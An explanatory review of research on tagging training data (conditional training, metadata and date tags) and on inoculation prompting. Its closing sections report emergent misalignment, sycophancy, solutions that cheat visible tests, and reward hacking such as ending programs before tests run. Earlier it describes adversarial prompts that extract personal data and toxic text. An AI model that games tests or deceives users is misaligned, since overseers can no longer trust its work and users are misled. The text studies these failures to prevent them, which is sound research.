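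Conditional training did little harm to language ability. Its scores in the table are within about a point of those for standard training, which is roughly the variation between repeated runs. The texts its models produced were somewhat less varied. The two regression methods reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the models' output less similar to GPT-3's, a similarity the researchers used as a second measure of ability.

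Code was the exception, as filtering produced the tidiest Python and was the only method to match standard training on a set of programming problems when the models had 100 attempts at each. Conditional training did no better on these problems than filtering or either kind of regression, so the claim that tagging does not reduce performance holds for the language tests but not for programming.

### Late tagging and hostile prompts

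Developers usually correct a model's behavior after pretraining. To test this approach, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50% or 90% of standard training and switched them to tagged text for the rest. The model trained on tagged text throughout produced 0.0013 detected items of personal data per character, compared with 0.0018 when only the second half of training used tags and 0.0023 when only the last tenth did. The gap was also large for toxicity.

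This shows that more tagged text helps, but not that early tagging helps in itself, because the late models also saw fewer tags. They had another disadvantage because adding two unfamiliar tokens to a trained model made it noticeably worse for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run.

The researchers also had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts meant to provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, it used the most successful prompts so far as examples for new ones. Conditional training and filtering resisted these prompts best overall. On toxicity and personal data, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than standard training after the tenth round. It took InstructGPT ten rounds to draw as much personal data from the model trained with tags from the start as it drew in one round from a model trained with tags only late in training.

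Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. No method made the models safe, since the attacks were still improving when the test stopped.

Some individual results were also worse than the averages suggest. The most effective toxic prompt scored 0.96 against the standard model and 0.16 against the conditional one, but the most effective personal-data prompt scored higher against the conditional model (0.058 versus 0.036). That prompt was a list of made-up email addresses, which the model apparently continued. The most effective Python prompt also scored higher against the conditional model, but its score includes the style errors in the prompt itself.

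### Why the model can learn from bad text

In Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis, conditional training appears as a case of Bayes' rule:

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

Suppose that 20% of the sentences beginning "The mayor is" in the training data are insults. The scorer marks 1% of the insults and 50% of the other sentences as good. After the "good" token, the probability of an insult is then

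(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.002 / 0.402 ≈ 0.5%

The model trains on every insult in the data and has to learn what insults look like to predict the "bad" token and the text that follows it, but this training does little to encourage insults after "good".

This explanation assumes that the scorer is accurate. If the scorer passed 10% of the insults instead of 1%, the probability would rise to almost 5%. The explanation also assumes that the model has enough tagged examples to distinguish the two kinds of text, and that it keeps following the token when the prompt favors the other kind.

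The last assumption is the weakest. A hostile prompt puts an insult directly after the "good" token, a combination that hardly ever occurs in training. The token and the insult then give the model conflicting evidence about what comes next. The success of the hostile prompts suggests that the insult often influences the output more than the token does.

### Return-conditioned policies

A closely related method in reinforcement learning is the return-conditioned policy, which learns from records of actions labeled with the reward that followed. When using the policy, the developer asks for an action that goes with a high reward. Korbak and colleagues compare their method to the decision transformer, a 2021 model of this type that trains on sequences of rewards, states and actions. The reward replaces the "good" token and can be any number, so the developer can ask for a mediocre result as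 well as an excellent one.

Asking a policy for a high reward can make it earn less on average when rewards depend on luck. Suppose an honest sales pitch always earns $50, while a wild promise earns $100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. In the records, only wild promises ever earned $100. A policy asked for $100 will make wild promises every time and earn $10 on average.

A toxicity score doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the sentence. But a developer who tagged legal letters by whether the client won would mark some bad arguments as good because they happened to succeed.

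### Larger models

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested tags in plain English on models with 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters. They split their training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. They then added a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" to the start of most of the clearly toxic samples, and a sentence saying the opposite to most of the clearly harmless ones. About 65% of the samples had no tag.

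The researchers measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. With the non-toxic tag before the prompt, this happened 61% less often than after standard training, and 69.5% less often in the largest model. Filtering reduced it by 17%, or 19.6% in the largest model. Without the tag before the prompt, the reduction from tagging fell by 54 percentage points to about 7%, which is less than filtering achieved.

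A filtered model behaves the same way for everyone, but a tagged model needs someone to supply the tag. The filtered model in this study also recognized offensive text well, probably because the researchers replaced the toxic samples with harmless ones instead of training on less text.

Simple tags worked better than precise ones. In the smallest model, tags that gave only a score of 0.1 or 0.5 reduced toxic output by 36%, while tags with the exact score reduced it by 7%.

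Google used control tokens to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2, a large commercial model from 2023. Korbak and colleagues report that Google got good results by adding the tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), which reviews what developers disclose about their training data, found that Google's report gives too little detail about the method.

### Tests from 2026

The warning token in the Safety Pretraining models works more as a signal to the search procedure than as an instruction. To test whether such tokens change how a model represents text internally, Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell safe from unsafe pages. Introducing the rewritten text earlier in pretraining made the classifier slightly more accurate, and introducing it together with the tags made a larger difference.

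Early tagging also had drawbacks. With the search procedure, models tagged from the start refused somewhat more harmless requests, though a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful. They were also easier to break with optimized strings of characters than models that first trained on safe text for 20% or 60% of the run.

The most ambitious test so far, *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), replaces the two tokens with 844 labels. The researchers wanted to avoid choosing a few qualities in advance, because a developer who later cared about another quality would have to pretrain again. They described each stretch of training text using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They then discarded unclear features and merged similar ones to get the labels.

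Their model, Mancelle-3B, reads these labels through a separate channel. The model can use the channel's contents when it processes the text, but the text can't change them. Otherwise, whoever writes the context would control the model's prediction of what kind of text comes next. Castillo and colleagues also spliced documents together to make the preceding text a poorer guide to what follows, which made the labels more useful for prediction.

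The researchers steered models toward concepts and then let attackers add text to the prompt to remove the concept from the answers. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded for 2 of 37 concepts with Mancelle-3B. It succeeded for 21 of 47 with Pythia, an older model of similar size that the researchers had fine-tuned to follow a concept stated in the prompt. Before the attack, the fine-tuned Pythia had expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B.

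A smaller version of Mancelle also beat an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, so the design itself seems to help. Altering the model's internal activity removed most of the steering, so the protection doesn't extend to people who can do that. Mancelle-3B also did slightly worse than Pythia on most ability tests, which the researchers attribute to repeating the same data almost ten times. Labeling took 5–10% of the total computation, but without the repetition it would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining.

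The study measured whether a concept appeared in the answer. A model that reliably mentions a concept may still apply a legal rule wrongly, so the results provide little evidence about outdated rules.

### The "bad" mode remains

A model that has learned what kind of text follows the token "bad" can produce such text on request. The models in the 2023 experiment tended to write toxic text after that token, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic tag can also be used to generate toxic text. In a milder example from *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023), the same model acted as a helpful or a very unhelpful chatbot depending on the descriptive tags before the conversation.

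Setting the probability of "bad" to zero stops the model from writing the token, but a user may still be able to put it in the prompt. A developer can refuse such input or delete the token from the model before release. This works only for special tokens, because a developer can't remove the ordinary words in a tag like "This is a toxic post" from the model's vocabulary. The model also remains capable of the bad behavior, and a hostile prompt or some fine-tuning could bring it out again. Filtering is safer in this respect if the weights will be public, though it has the drawbacks described earlier.

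### Prompts without a tag

If every training sentence has a token before it, ordinary text without tokens is unfamiliar to the model. Korbak and colleagues therefore left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the models' general ability and had almost no effect on their behavior.

Leaving more text untagged helps the model handle prompts without tags, but it also teaches the model to continue them as a model trained on the pooled data without tags would. This may explain the 7% reduction in the study with 65% untagged samples. A company that runs its own chatbot can avoid the problem by automatically adding the tag to every conversation. Mancelle-3B predicts its own labels when nobody supplies them, so it can be used without tags, but the context then regains some influence over its output.

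### Good by whose rules?

For records made under different rules, the main difficulty is deciding what "good" means. In the earlier example with 700 "yes" records from regime A and 300 "no" records from regime B, a scorer could approve every record that was right when someone made it, or only those that are right under B. If the developer always asks for "good" and the model samples its answers, the error rates are:

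| Meaning of "good" | Wrong on questions under B | Wrong on questions under A |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the record's own rules | 70% | 30% |
| Right under B's rules | 0% | 100% |

With the broader meaning, all 1,000 records get the same tag and the model learns the same mixture as before. The narrower meaning works for B, but it puts A's correct answers in the same category as spam and mistakes. A German lawyer's advice from 2023 to print and sign an objection would count as bad, and no tag would get the model to give that advice when asked about a dispute from that year.

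Korbak accepts a more general version of this objection, that a single score can't express the variety of human preferences. In two studies cited in the thesis, annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. Korbak suggests taking several worldviews into account when scoring. That may help with moral disagreements, but an average of A's and B's rules would be wrong for both tenants.

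Using more tags is a better remedy. *MOSAIC* (2026) gives each category of safety rule its own small set of learned tokens, which a developer can switch on or off without retraining the model. Ten categories allow 1,024 combinations, and the method has to keep the tokens from interfering with one another or making the model refuse harmless requests. Two tags would be enough for the 1,000 records, one for A and one for B, but they would show which rules applied rather than how good the answer was.

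## Tagging by source, place and date

A tag can also give a record's website, country or year, so nobody has to decide whose rules to judge the record by. A German lawyer's advice from 2023 gets the tag "Germany, 2023", and a model can learn it as correct for that place and time. The tags are only as accurate as the dates and labels they are based on, many of which are wrong or missing.

### How MeCo attaches a tag

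Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, describe a simple method named MeCo, which uses the website each document came from. Training has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, every document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the text. The model reads the tag but trains only to predict the document, so the tag's own tokens don't count in the loss. In early tests, counting them made the model slightly worse.
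2. For the last 10%, the model trains on ordinary documents without tags. This stage, the cooldown, teaches it to work when nobody supplies a tag.

Web corpora usually include the address of each page, so adding the tags takes almost no extra work. The tag goes first so that the model can use it in every prediction that follows.

The researchers trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. The table shows the models' average scores on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, with no tag in the test questions.

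| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No tags | 55.7 |
| No tags, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| Tags throughout | 50.3 |
| Tags on 90% of documents, mixed with untagged ones | 56.4 |
| Tags for the first 90%, then none (MeCo) | 56.7 |

MeCo matched a model trained on 50% more text. When all its training text was tagged, the model depended so heavily on the tags that it scored more than five points lower without them.

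The gain was a single point, and the researchers had the resources for only one run per setting. Scores rose 5.2 points on one set of science questions but fell 1.6 points on questions about social situations. Still, MeCo helped at every model size tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on three web corpora.

Gao and colleagues then varied what the tag contained. Replacing each website's name with a random string gave the same score, 56.7. Keeping only the ending, such as "org", gave 56.2. A topic of two or three words written by a language model gave 56.6, but generating the topics took about as much computing time as training the model. The benefit therefore seems to come from marking which documents belong together, even if the tag itself is meaningless.

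By that reasoning, a developer could mark each set of rules with an arbitrary code without making training less effective. But a user can supply a readable tag without a codebook, and the model may be able to interpret one it has never seen. Putting a suitable web address before each test question raised the MeCo model's average to 57.2, although some of the addresses were invented. The same addresses made almost no difference to the model trained without tags.

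The MeCo model could still use tags after the cooldown had trained it to work without them. On common-sense questions without worked examples, it scored 54.7 with no web address in the prompt, 60.9 with a trivia website's address and 53.6 with 4chan's. Adding Wikipedia's address also made its writing less toxic.

### Which tags speed training and which only steer

Later studies disagree about how much neutral tags help and which kinds are useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. It compared three kinds of tags, which were full web addresses, quality scores, and labels for topic and format. The 10% of documents left untagged were spread throughout training instead of kept for the end, so that every intermediate version of the model could work without tags.

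Only the web address sped up training. A model trained with it needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion tokens without tags. But this advantage appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. With those examples, the model trained with web addresses scored 47.8 on average and the one trained without tags scored 46.7. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7.

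Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain. Their MeCo model scored 46.7, the same as the untagged one. They suggest that different data, models or testing software may be responsible. The mixed results are a reason to treat a saving of a third as possible rather than typical.

The same group partly revised its conclusion in Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*. The earlier quality score had only three levels, and the labels for topic and format allowed 576 combinations. The new study added a quality score at least ten times finer and free descriptions of topic and format written by a language model. These are the average scores with five worked examples:

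| Tag before the text | Coarse version | Fine version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Quality score | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Web address | not tested | 47.7 |

Tagging with fine-grained quality scores reduced the training text needed by about as much as tagging with web addresses did, and fine-grained topic tags reduced it by about half as much. Combining the address with the fine-grained quality score sped up early training but gave no further benefit by the end. The differences are again around a point, though each result above the untagged one is an average of three runs.

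If training speeds up because tags are detailed, a tag with a court and a year should help more than one with only "Germany". But a coarse tag can still steer a model. In the first study, the model trained with topic and format labels did not learn faster, but its score rose from 46.7 to 47.5 when the test questions came with a suitable label.

A developer can also exaggerate a tag's effect. The model predicts the next word twice, once with the tag and once without, and the developer combines the two predictions:

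p(word) ∝ p₀(word) · (p_tag(word) / p₀(word))^γ

p₀ is the probability without the tag, and p_tag is the probability with it. A γ of 1 gives the ordinary tagged prediction, and Fan and colleagues used 1.5. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and the tag raises the probability of the first from 20% to 40%. A γ of 1.5 raises it further, to about 52%, which makes the first word more likely than the second. This could help when a model has learned the rules of a regime but gives the tag too little weight. But the combined probabilities no longer represent what the model learned from the data, so a developer can't read them as estimates of how likely an answer is to be right.

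StepFun, a Chinese company, tagged the training data for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a released model with 196 billion parameters, of which it uses 11 billion for any one token. Each training example began with a readable description of its type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, subject and source. StepFun trained the model on more than 17 trillion tokens.

For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also trained to predict these descriptions. StepFun then kept them in the text but stopped counting them in the loss, reasoning that the model had by then learned to use them. The company's account cites earlier research for the method's benefits but does not compare the model with an untagged one, so it shows that tagging is practical at this scale but not how much it helped. The fields it lists include neither a date nor a country.

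### How tags can weaken a model's use of context

A model that always receives a tag has less need to infer the context. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They used artificial languages, so they knew which rules had produced each sequence.

A grammar in their experiment builds a sequence in five steps, and each step follows one of two sets of rules, so there are 32 possible grammars. A full tag has five parts, one for each step, and identifies the grammar exactly. The researchers put tags on half of the training sequences and blank placeholders on the rest. They then gave each model the start of an untagged sequence and checked whether the model could finish it grammatically.

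| Parts of the tag shown in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With short prompts, the models trained on detailed tags failed almost completely. With longer prompts, they caught up with the untagged model, and those trained with one or three parts of the tag did somewhat better than it. For models trained with three or five parts of the tag, simple classifiers trained on the internal activations could barely identify which grammar was in use after five tokens.

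The mixture formula helps explain this. A tag in training makes it easier for the model to learn what people do under each regime, p(a | s, r). It also removes the need to estimate which regime applies, p(r | s), because the model can read the regime from the tag and ignore the clues in the text.

In the earlier example, 30% of records come from regime B, and a court's name is four times as common in B's records as in A's. A model that has learned this clue properly gives B a probability of 63% when it sees the name. A model trained with tags might learn the clue only partly and treat the name as twice as common. It would then give B 46%, and its chance of error on a question under B's rules would be 54% instead of 37%. With five independent clues of this strength, even the second model would give B 93%, so it should make few errors on long documents.

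Average loss, the usual measure of training progress, would not have revealed the problem. On untagged text, it was almost the same for all the models, even at the fifth token. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid tags more detailed than a model could infer from a typical prompt. This partly conflicts with the finding that detailed tags speed training, although both groups found that tagged models did best with long prompts.

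The failure may be less severe in practice, because the grammars are far simpler than natural language and the experiment had no cooldown at the end. A tag placed after the text might also help. In the later study, Fan and colleagues trained models to predict such a tag after reading the document, and the best of them matched a model trained without tags while using 20% less text. A tag in that position can't steer what the model writes, but predicting it gives the model practice in working out the context. Fan and colleagues did not test whether this helps with short prompts.

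### MAPLE and news from different countries

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), the closest test of tagging by jurisdiction, trained models on English-language news from countries in Africa, America, Asia and Europe. Half of the main models trained on articles preceded by a web address, country and continent, and their counterparts trained on the same articles without these tags.

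Thirty-three models had 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, and two had 3 billion. Some trained on text from a single continent and others on text from all four, but each trained on 41.9 billion tokens. Within each pair, the data, design and length of training were the same, so any difference should come from the tags or from chance variation between runs.

To test the models, the researchers had GPT-5.4 generate questions and kept 1,700 that don't name a country but have different answers in different places. One question is which department releases census figures. The answer is the Department of Census and Statistics in Sri Lanka and the Registrar General and Census Commissioner in India. Each model answered every question twice, once for each of two countries, by choosing among four options. The main measure was the paired switch rate, the share of questions on which the model preferred the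 locally correct answer in both versions.

Telling a model the country at test time could make it switch behavior even if it had been trained without tags. The researchers therefore tested models trained with and without tags, each with and without tags at test time.

| Model size | Tags in training | Country not stated in use | Country stated in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | No | 0% | 6.04% |
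| 1 billion | Yes | 0% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion | No | 0% | 21.36% |
| 3 billion | Yes | 0% | 24.13% |

The zeros are inevitable because the two versions of a question are identical when no country is stated. The last column separates the effect of stating the country from the effect of training with tags. At 3 billion parameters, stating the country took an untagged model from 0% to 21.36%, and training with tags added another 2.77 points. At 1 billion, the gains were 6.04 and 1.74 points. Most of the switching came from stating the country when asking.

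Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize that the gain from training tags grew with model size. It did grow in absolute terms, but relative to the untagged model it shrank from 29% to 13%. The comparison between sizes is also imperfect because the prompts differed. For example, the prompt for the smaller models stated that the question was about Sri Lanka, while the prompt for the larger ones included an instruction to answer for Sri Lanka and not a different country. Even the best model failed to switch its answer on three quarters of the questions.

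The study also reports larger gains in ordinary accuracy on these questions, 6.7 points for the smaller models and 9.2 for the larger ones. Those figures compare a model that had tags in both training and use with one that had no tags in either, so they combine the effect of training with tags and the effect of using them afterward.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the main result. The researchers trained each model only once, and a different run might shift the switch rate by a point or two. A language model wrote the questions, although three people reviewed a sample of 50 and a majority of them accepted 46. The questions mostly test whether a model knows the name of a local institution or event, which is easier than applying a local rule to a dispute. However, the larger tagged model also gained 5.1 points on an outside test of social norms, and the advantage of tagging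 persisted after the researchers lightly trained the models to follow instructions with the tags still in place.

The web address alone lowered perplexity on new articles almost as much as the full tag did. The country or continent alone helped less. About 43% of the addresses contained a country code, and an address also identifies the publisher. Developers who reduce a corpus to plain text discard this information.

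Tags did not make up for missing data. The researchers trained eight 1-billion-parameter models, each on data from three continents, some with tags and some without, and tested them on news from the continent left out. Perplexity rose whichever continent was missing, even with tags.

The models also depended on tags. In a check with a second model design, the model trained with tags predicted tagged articles better than the model trained without them (a perplexity of 9.33 versus 9.85). On articles without tags, it did worse than the other model (10.45 versus 9.97), though the margins of error overlap. MeCo's cooldown is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

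### Dates as tags

When rules change over time, a date is an obvious tag for records of behavior. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, put a timestamp before each passage while training T5, one of Google's language models. The model could then use a date when answering, and further training on newly dated text could update it quickly. Training for a later model, TempoBERT, sometimes hides the timestamp so that the model learns to predict it from the passage.

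A model will not necessarily learn to use the dates in its training text. *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested this with records from 2000 to 2024 about 25,000 invented people. A typical record began "In 2010" and gave a person's birthday, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Some models trained on each person's records in chronological order, and others trained on the same records shuffled.

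The shuffled models could answer questions about any year. The chronological ones knew the most recent records well but did badly on earlier years, even though every record carried its date. Zhao and Zhu explain the difference by measuring what the year adds to a prediction:

value of the year = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with it

This equals the conditional mutual information between the year and the answer, which is how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the answer when the person and the question are already known.

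Suppose someone works for one company for twelve years and for another for the next twelve. If a model trains on these 24 yearly records in random order and ignores the year, it can do no better than give each employer a probability of 50%, which is a loss of one bit per record. Using the year can reduce that loss to zero. In chronological order, the records that a model trains on around the same time nearly always name the same employer. The model can then predict the employer without the year, so using the year reduces the loss by almost nothing, and training does little to teach the model to use it.

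This suggests mixing old and new records when a developer has them from several regimes. A date tag should help most when records that give different answers to the same situation appear close together in training. It should help least when the developer trains on one month of web pages at a time, in order, as in some of the TiC-LM runs.

Training in chronological order made models easier to update. Zhao and Zhu trained each model on a new fact until it ranked the new fact above the outdated one. Models trained in chronological order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps than those trained on shuffled data. Timestamps helped the shuffled models here too. For the largest, with 682 million parameters, timestamps cut the number of steps from 118 to 87.5.

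The researchers combined the two approaches by shuffling the older records and putting only the recent ones in order. The resulting model answered questions about both past and present accurately and took fewer steps to update than a fully shuffled one. When the same arrangement was used for invented software tools whose settings changed between versions, the model gave the latest setting 98% to 99% of the time and retained the older ones. In both experiments every record was short, clean and correctly dated, which web pages rarely are.

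### Separate experts for each period

A date can also select which parts of a model to use. Faro and colleagues trained six separate language models, or experts, for TiMoE, each on web pages from one two-year period between 2013 and 2024. When a question comes with a date, the system excludes every expert trained on later pages and takes a weighted average of the others' predictions:

p(word) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(word)

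Here pₖ is the prediction of expert *k*, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The system can't use later pages, because the experts trained on them don't contribute to the answer.

Splitting the pages among experts reduced general ability. On eight standard tests, a single model trained on all the pages averaged 52.5%, while the best combinations of experts averaged 49.6% and the experts on their own averaged 47.8%. Each expert was trained on only 9% to 25% of the text, so it had much less from which to learn grammar and common knowledge.

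In return, TiMoE did better on questions whose answers changed over time. On about 10,000 of them, its two versions with learned weights scored about three percentage points higher than general models several times the size of a single expert. The general models received the date in the prompt, while TiMoE used it to choose its experts.

Excluding later experts doesn't guarantee that the system will favor the current rule. Suppose a rule changed at the start of 2023, and each expert learned the rule of its own period. If the system weights all six experts equally for a question from 2024, the old rule gets a probability of five in six. Learned weights can correct for this, and in the tests the system gave fewer outdated answers than the general models did. Another version used only the expert for the matching period, which avoids the problem but loses everything the other experts learned.

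### Whether models learn to trust a source

Tags identify the kind of text a model is reading, and they may also affect how much the model learns from it. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model memorized invented biographies better when each began with a special token that distinguished it from unrelated training data.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model can learn that one source is reliable and another isn't. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions linking each alias to a person, and on questions and answers that gave facts about the person but used the alias instead of the name.

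Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of two sources. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions from the second never did. For example, if a definition from the first source identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to what "xyz" did was "queen". Because the strings were random, the model could learn which source was reliable only from the training data.

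In a second round, the model was trained on definitions of new aliases from both sources, without questions or answers to check them against. Its answers to later questions about these aliases followed the reliable source's definitions more often, although both sets of definitions were now equally accurate. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different aliases and strings.

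Further tests supported this interpretation. When each source was right half the time, the model treated them alike. When the first source was right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag so heavily that it absorbed that source's false definitions more than the other source's true ones. The effect became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It also appeared in small image classifiers, so it isn't limited to language.

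Contrary to the main effect, when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those from the reliable source. They can't explain this difference, which disappeared when they combined the two rounds of training. They are also unsure why the main effect occurs. Training may make the updates from reliable definitions point in the same direction as the updates from the matching answers, so that later definitions with the same tag also change the model's answers.

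The experiments used artificial data, but a similar effect could matter for old rules. Suppose a developer tags superseded statutes as "repealed" and trains mostly on current disputes, where those statutes give the wrong answer. The model might treat the tag as a sign of an unhelpful source and learn less from any old statute added later. Including correctly dated disputes from before the change would reward the model for also learning the old law.

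## Stating the rules in post-training examples

A post-training dataset of only a few thousand examples can change how a model behaves in every kind of conversation. To limit the change, a developer can add to each example a sentence that asks for the recorded behavior or explains why it was acceptable. The model can already interpret such a sentence, whereas it has to learn what a pretraining tag means from the text that follows the tag.

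### Why a few examples can change a model everywhere

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces worse behavior in unrelated settings. In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and a language model grades the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

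Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Only the requests differed between the two datasets, so the misalignment depended on the stated purpose and not on the code alone.

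This is probably because the model learns from the examples what sort of assistant would write them. Planting security holes in a stranger's program suggests malice, unlike writing them for a class. Making the model more malicious in general raises the probability of all the insecure answers at once, and training seems to produce that change more easily than a habit limited to code. The model trained on old bird names seems to have generalized from its examples in a similar way.

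Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not.

### How the added instruction works

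Tan and colleagues proposed a remedy in October 2025, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. The groups had been testing the same idea separately and settled on one name for it. Inoculation prompting has four steps:

1. The developer takes training examples whose answers combine something useful with something unwanted.
2. The developer adds an instruction to each prompt that asks for the unwanted part, and leaves the answers as they are.
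3. The model trains on the altered examples in the usual way.
4. In use, the developer leaves the instruction out.

Tan and colleagues tried this on school mathematics problems whose answers were in Spanish and in all capitals. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on three versions of the data, then told each model only to be a helpful and concise assistant.

| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
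|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

With the neutral instruction, the model learned both habits and mostly wrote Spanish in capitals. With the other instructions, it mainly learned the habit that the instruction did not mention. The model trained with the Spanish instruction usually wrote English in capitals, even though no training answer was in English. How often it did this depended on the test prompt, and the rate fell to 35% when the prompt did not ask for a concise answer.

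The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the behavior easier to predict. Training changes a model most where it predicts the answers badly. Without an instruction, the model gives a Spanish answer to an English question a low probability, and training can raise it by making the model more likely to answer in Spanish in general. After an instruction to speak Spanish, the same answer is already probable, so training has little left to change. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more probable, so the model still learns those.

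Wichers and colleagues express this as a formula. It compares the level of a trait in the training answers with the level that the instruction already produces in the untrained model:

change without the instruction = k · (level in the training answers − level produced by the instruction)

Here k is the share of a change learned with the instruction present that carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose the training answers score 90 out of 100 for flattery and the untrained model scores 10. Ordinary training, without the instruction, raises the model's score to 90. If an instruction to flatter already raises the untrained model's score to 80, training adds only 10 points, and with k = 1 the model scores 20 once the instruction is removed. If the instruction raises the untrained model's score only to 30, training adds 60 points, and the model scores 70 once the instruction is removed.

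In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was consistently close to 1. The researchers also observed a side effect that the formula predicts. They wanted one model to learn empathy but not playfulness, so they instructed it to be playful during training. Because playful answers tend to be empathetic too, the instruction accounted for both traits, and the model learned neither.

A developer can therefore compare instructions before training by checking how strongly each one produces the unwanted behavior. In four tests, the correlation between this measure and the instruction's later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The check failed for a base model that didn't follow instructions.

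The instruction works only if it is meaningful to the model. An arbitrary string didn't reduce the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and neither did a sentence similar in style to the instruction that didn't mention the fault in the code. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a model on the fact that someone named Alice speaks German. "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against German answers, but it failed without the earlier training.

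A competing explanation is that the model ties whatever it learns to the prompt it saw in training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to this, since any fixed prompt could produce that part. This can't explain the whole effect, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse. But to the extent that it is true, a model may also tie the useful behavior to the training prompt and lose it when deployed without that prompt.

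### Results of the first experiments

Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code, cheating on graded tasks and the unpopular tastes. It nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in all three cases. The models still wrote insecure code and cheated on tasks like those in training, probably because the instruction described malice rather than these habits. A developer who wants to suppress a particular outdated rule would have to mention that rule in the instruction.

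Wichers and colleagues tested four other kinds of data:

- Python solutions that returned the one answer a visible test checked for. With two of the four instructions tried, a small model solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training solution was a cheat.
- Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating. The researchers then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that the misleading pattern had cost.
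- Mathematics conversations in which the user was always right and the assistant always agreed. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to approve wrong answers later. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.
- About 24,000 persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit's Change My View forum. Four of five instructions made the model's replies less abusive than a safety instruction added only in use, and slightly more persuasive.

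The method caused no significant loss of performance when the data contained none of the unwanted behavior, so adding the instruction to more data than necessary may do little harm. However, a model trained on inoffensive Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general, and two of six models became more likely to misbehave on request. Preliminary results on the coding and Reddit data suggest that the protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the instruction gradually loses its original meaning for the model.

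### Anthropic's use in reinforcement learning

A model can pass some coding tasks by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests run. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a model learns to do it more often if reinforcement learning rewards it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that reward hacking in a production training setup led to other kinds of misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues recount that inoculation prompting reduced that misalignment by 75–90% and that Anthropic began using the method to train Claude. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites Anthropic's risk reports for the method's use with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

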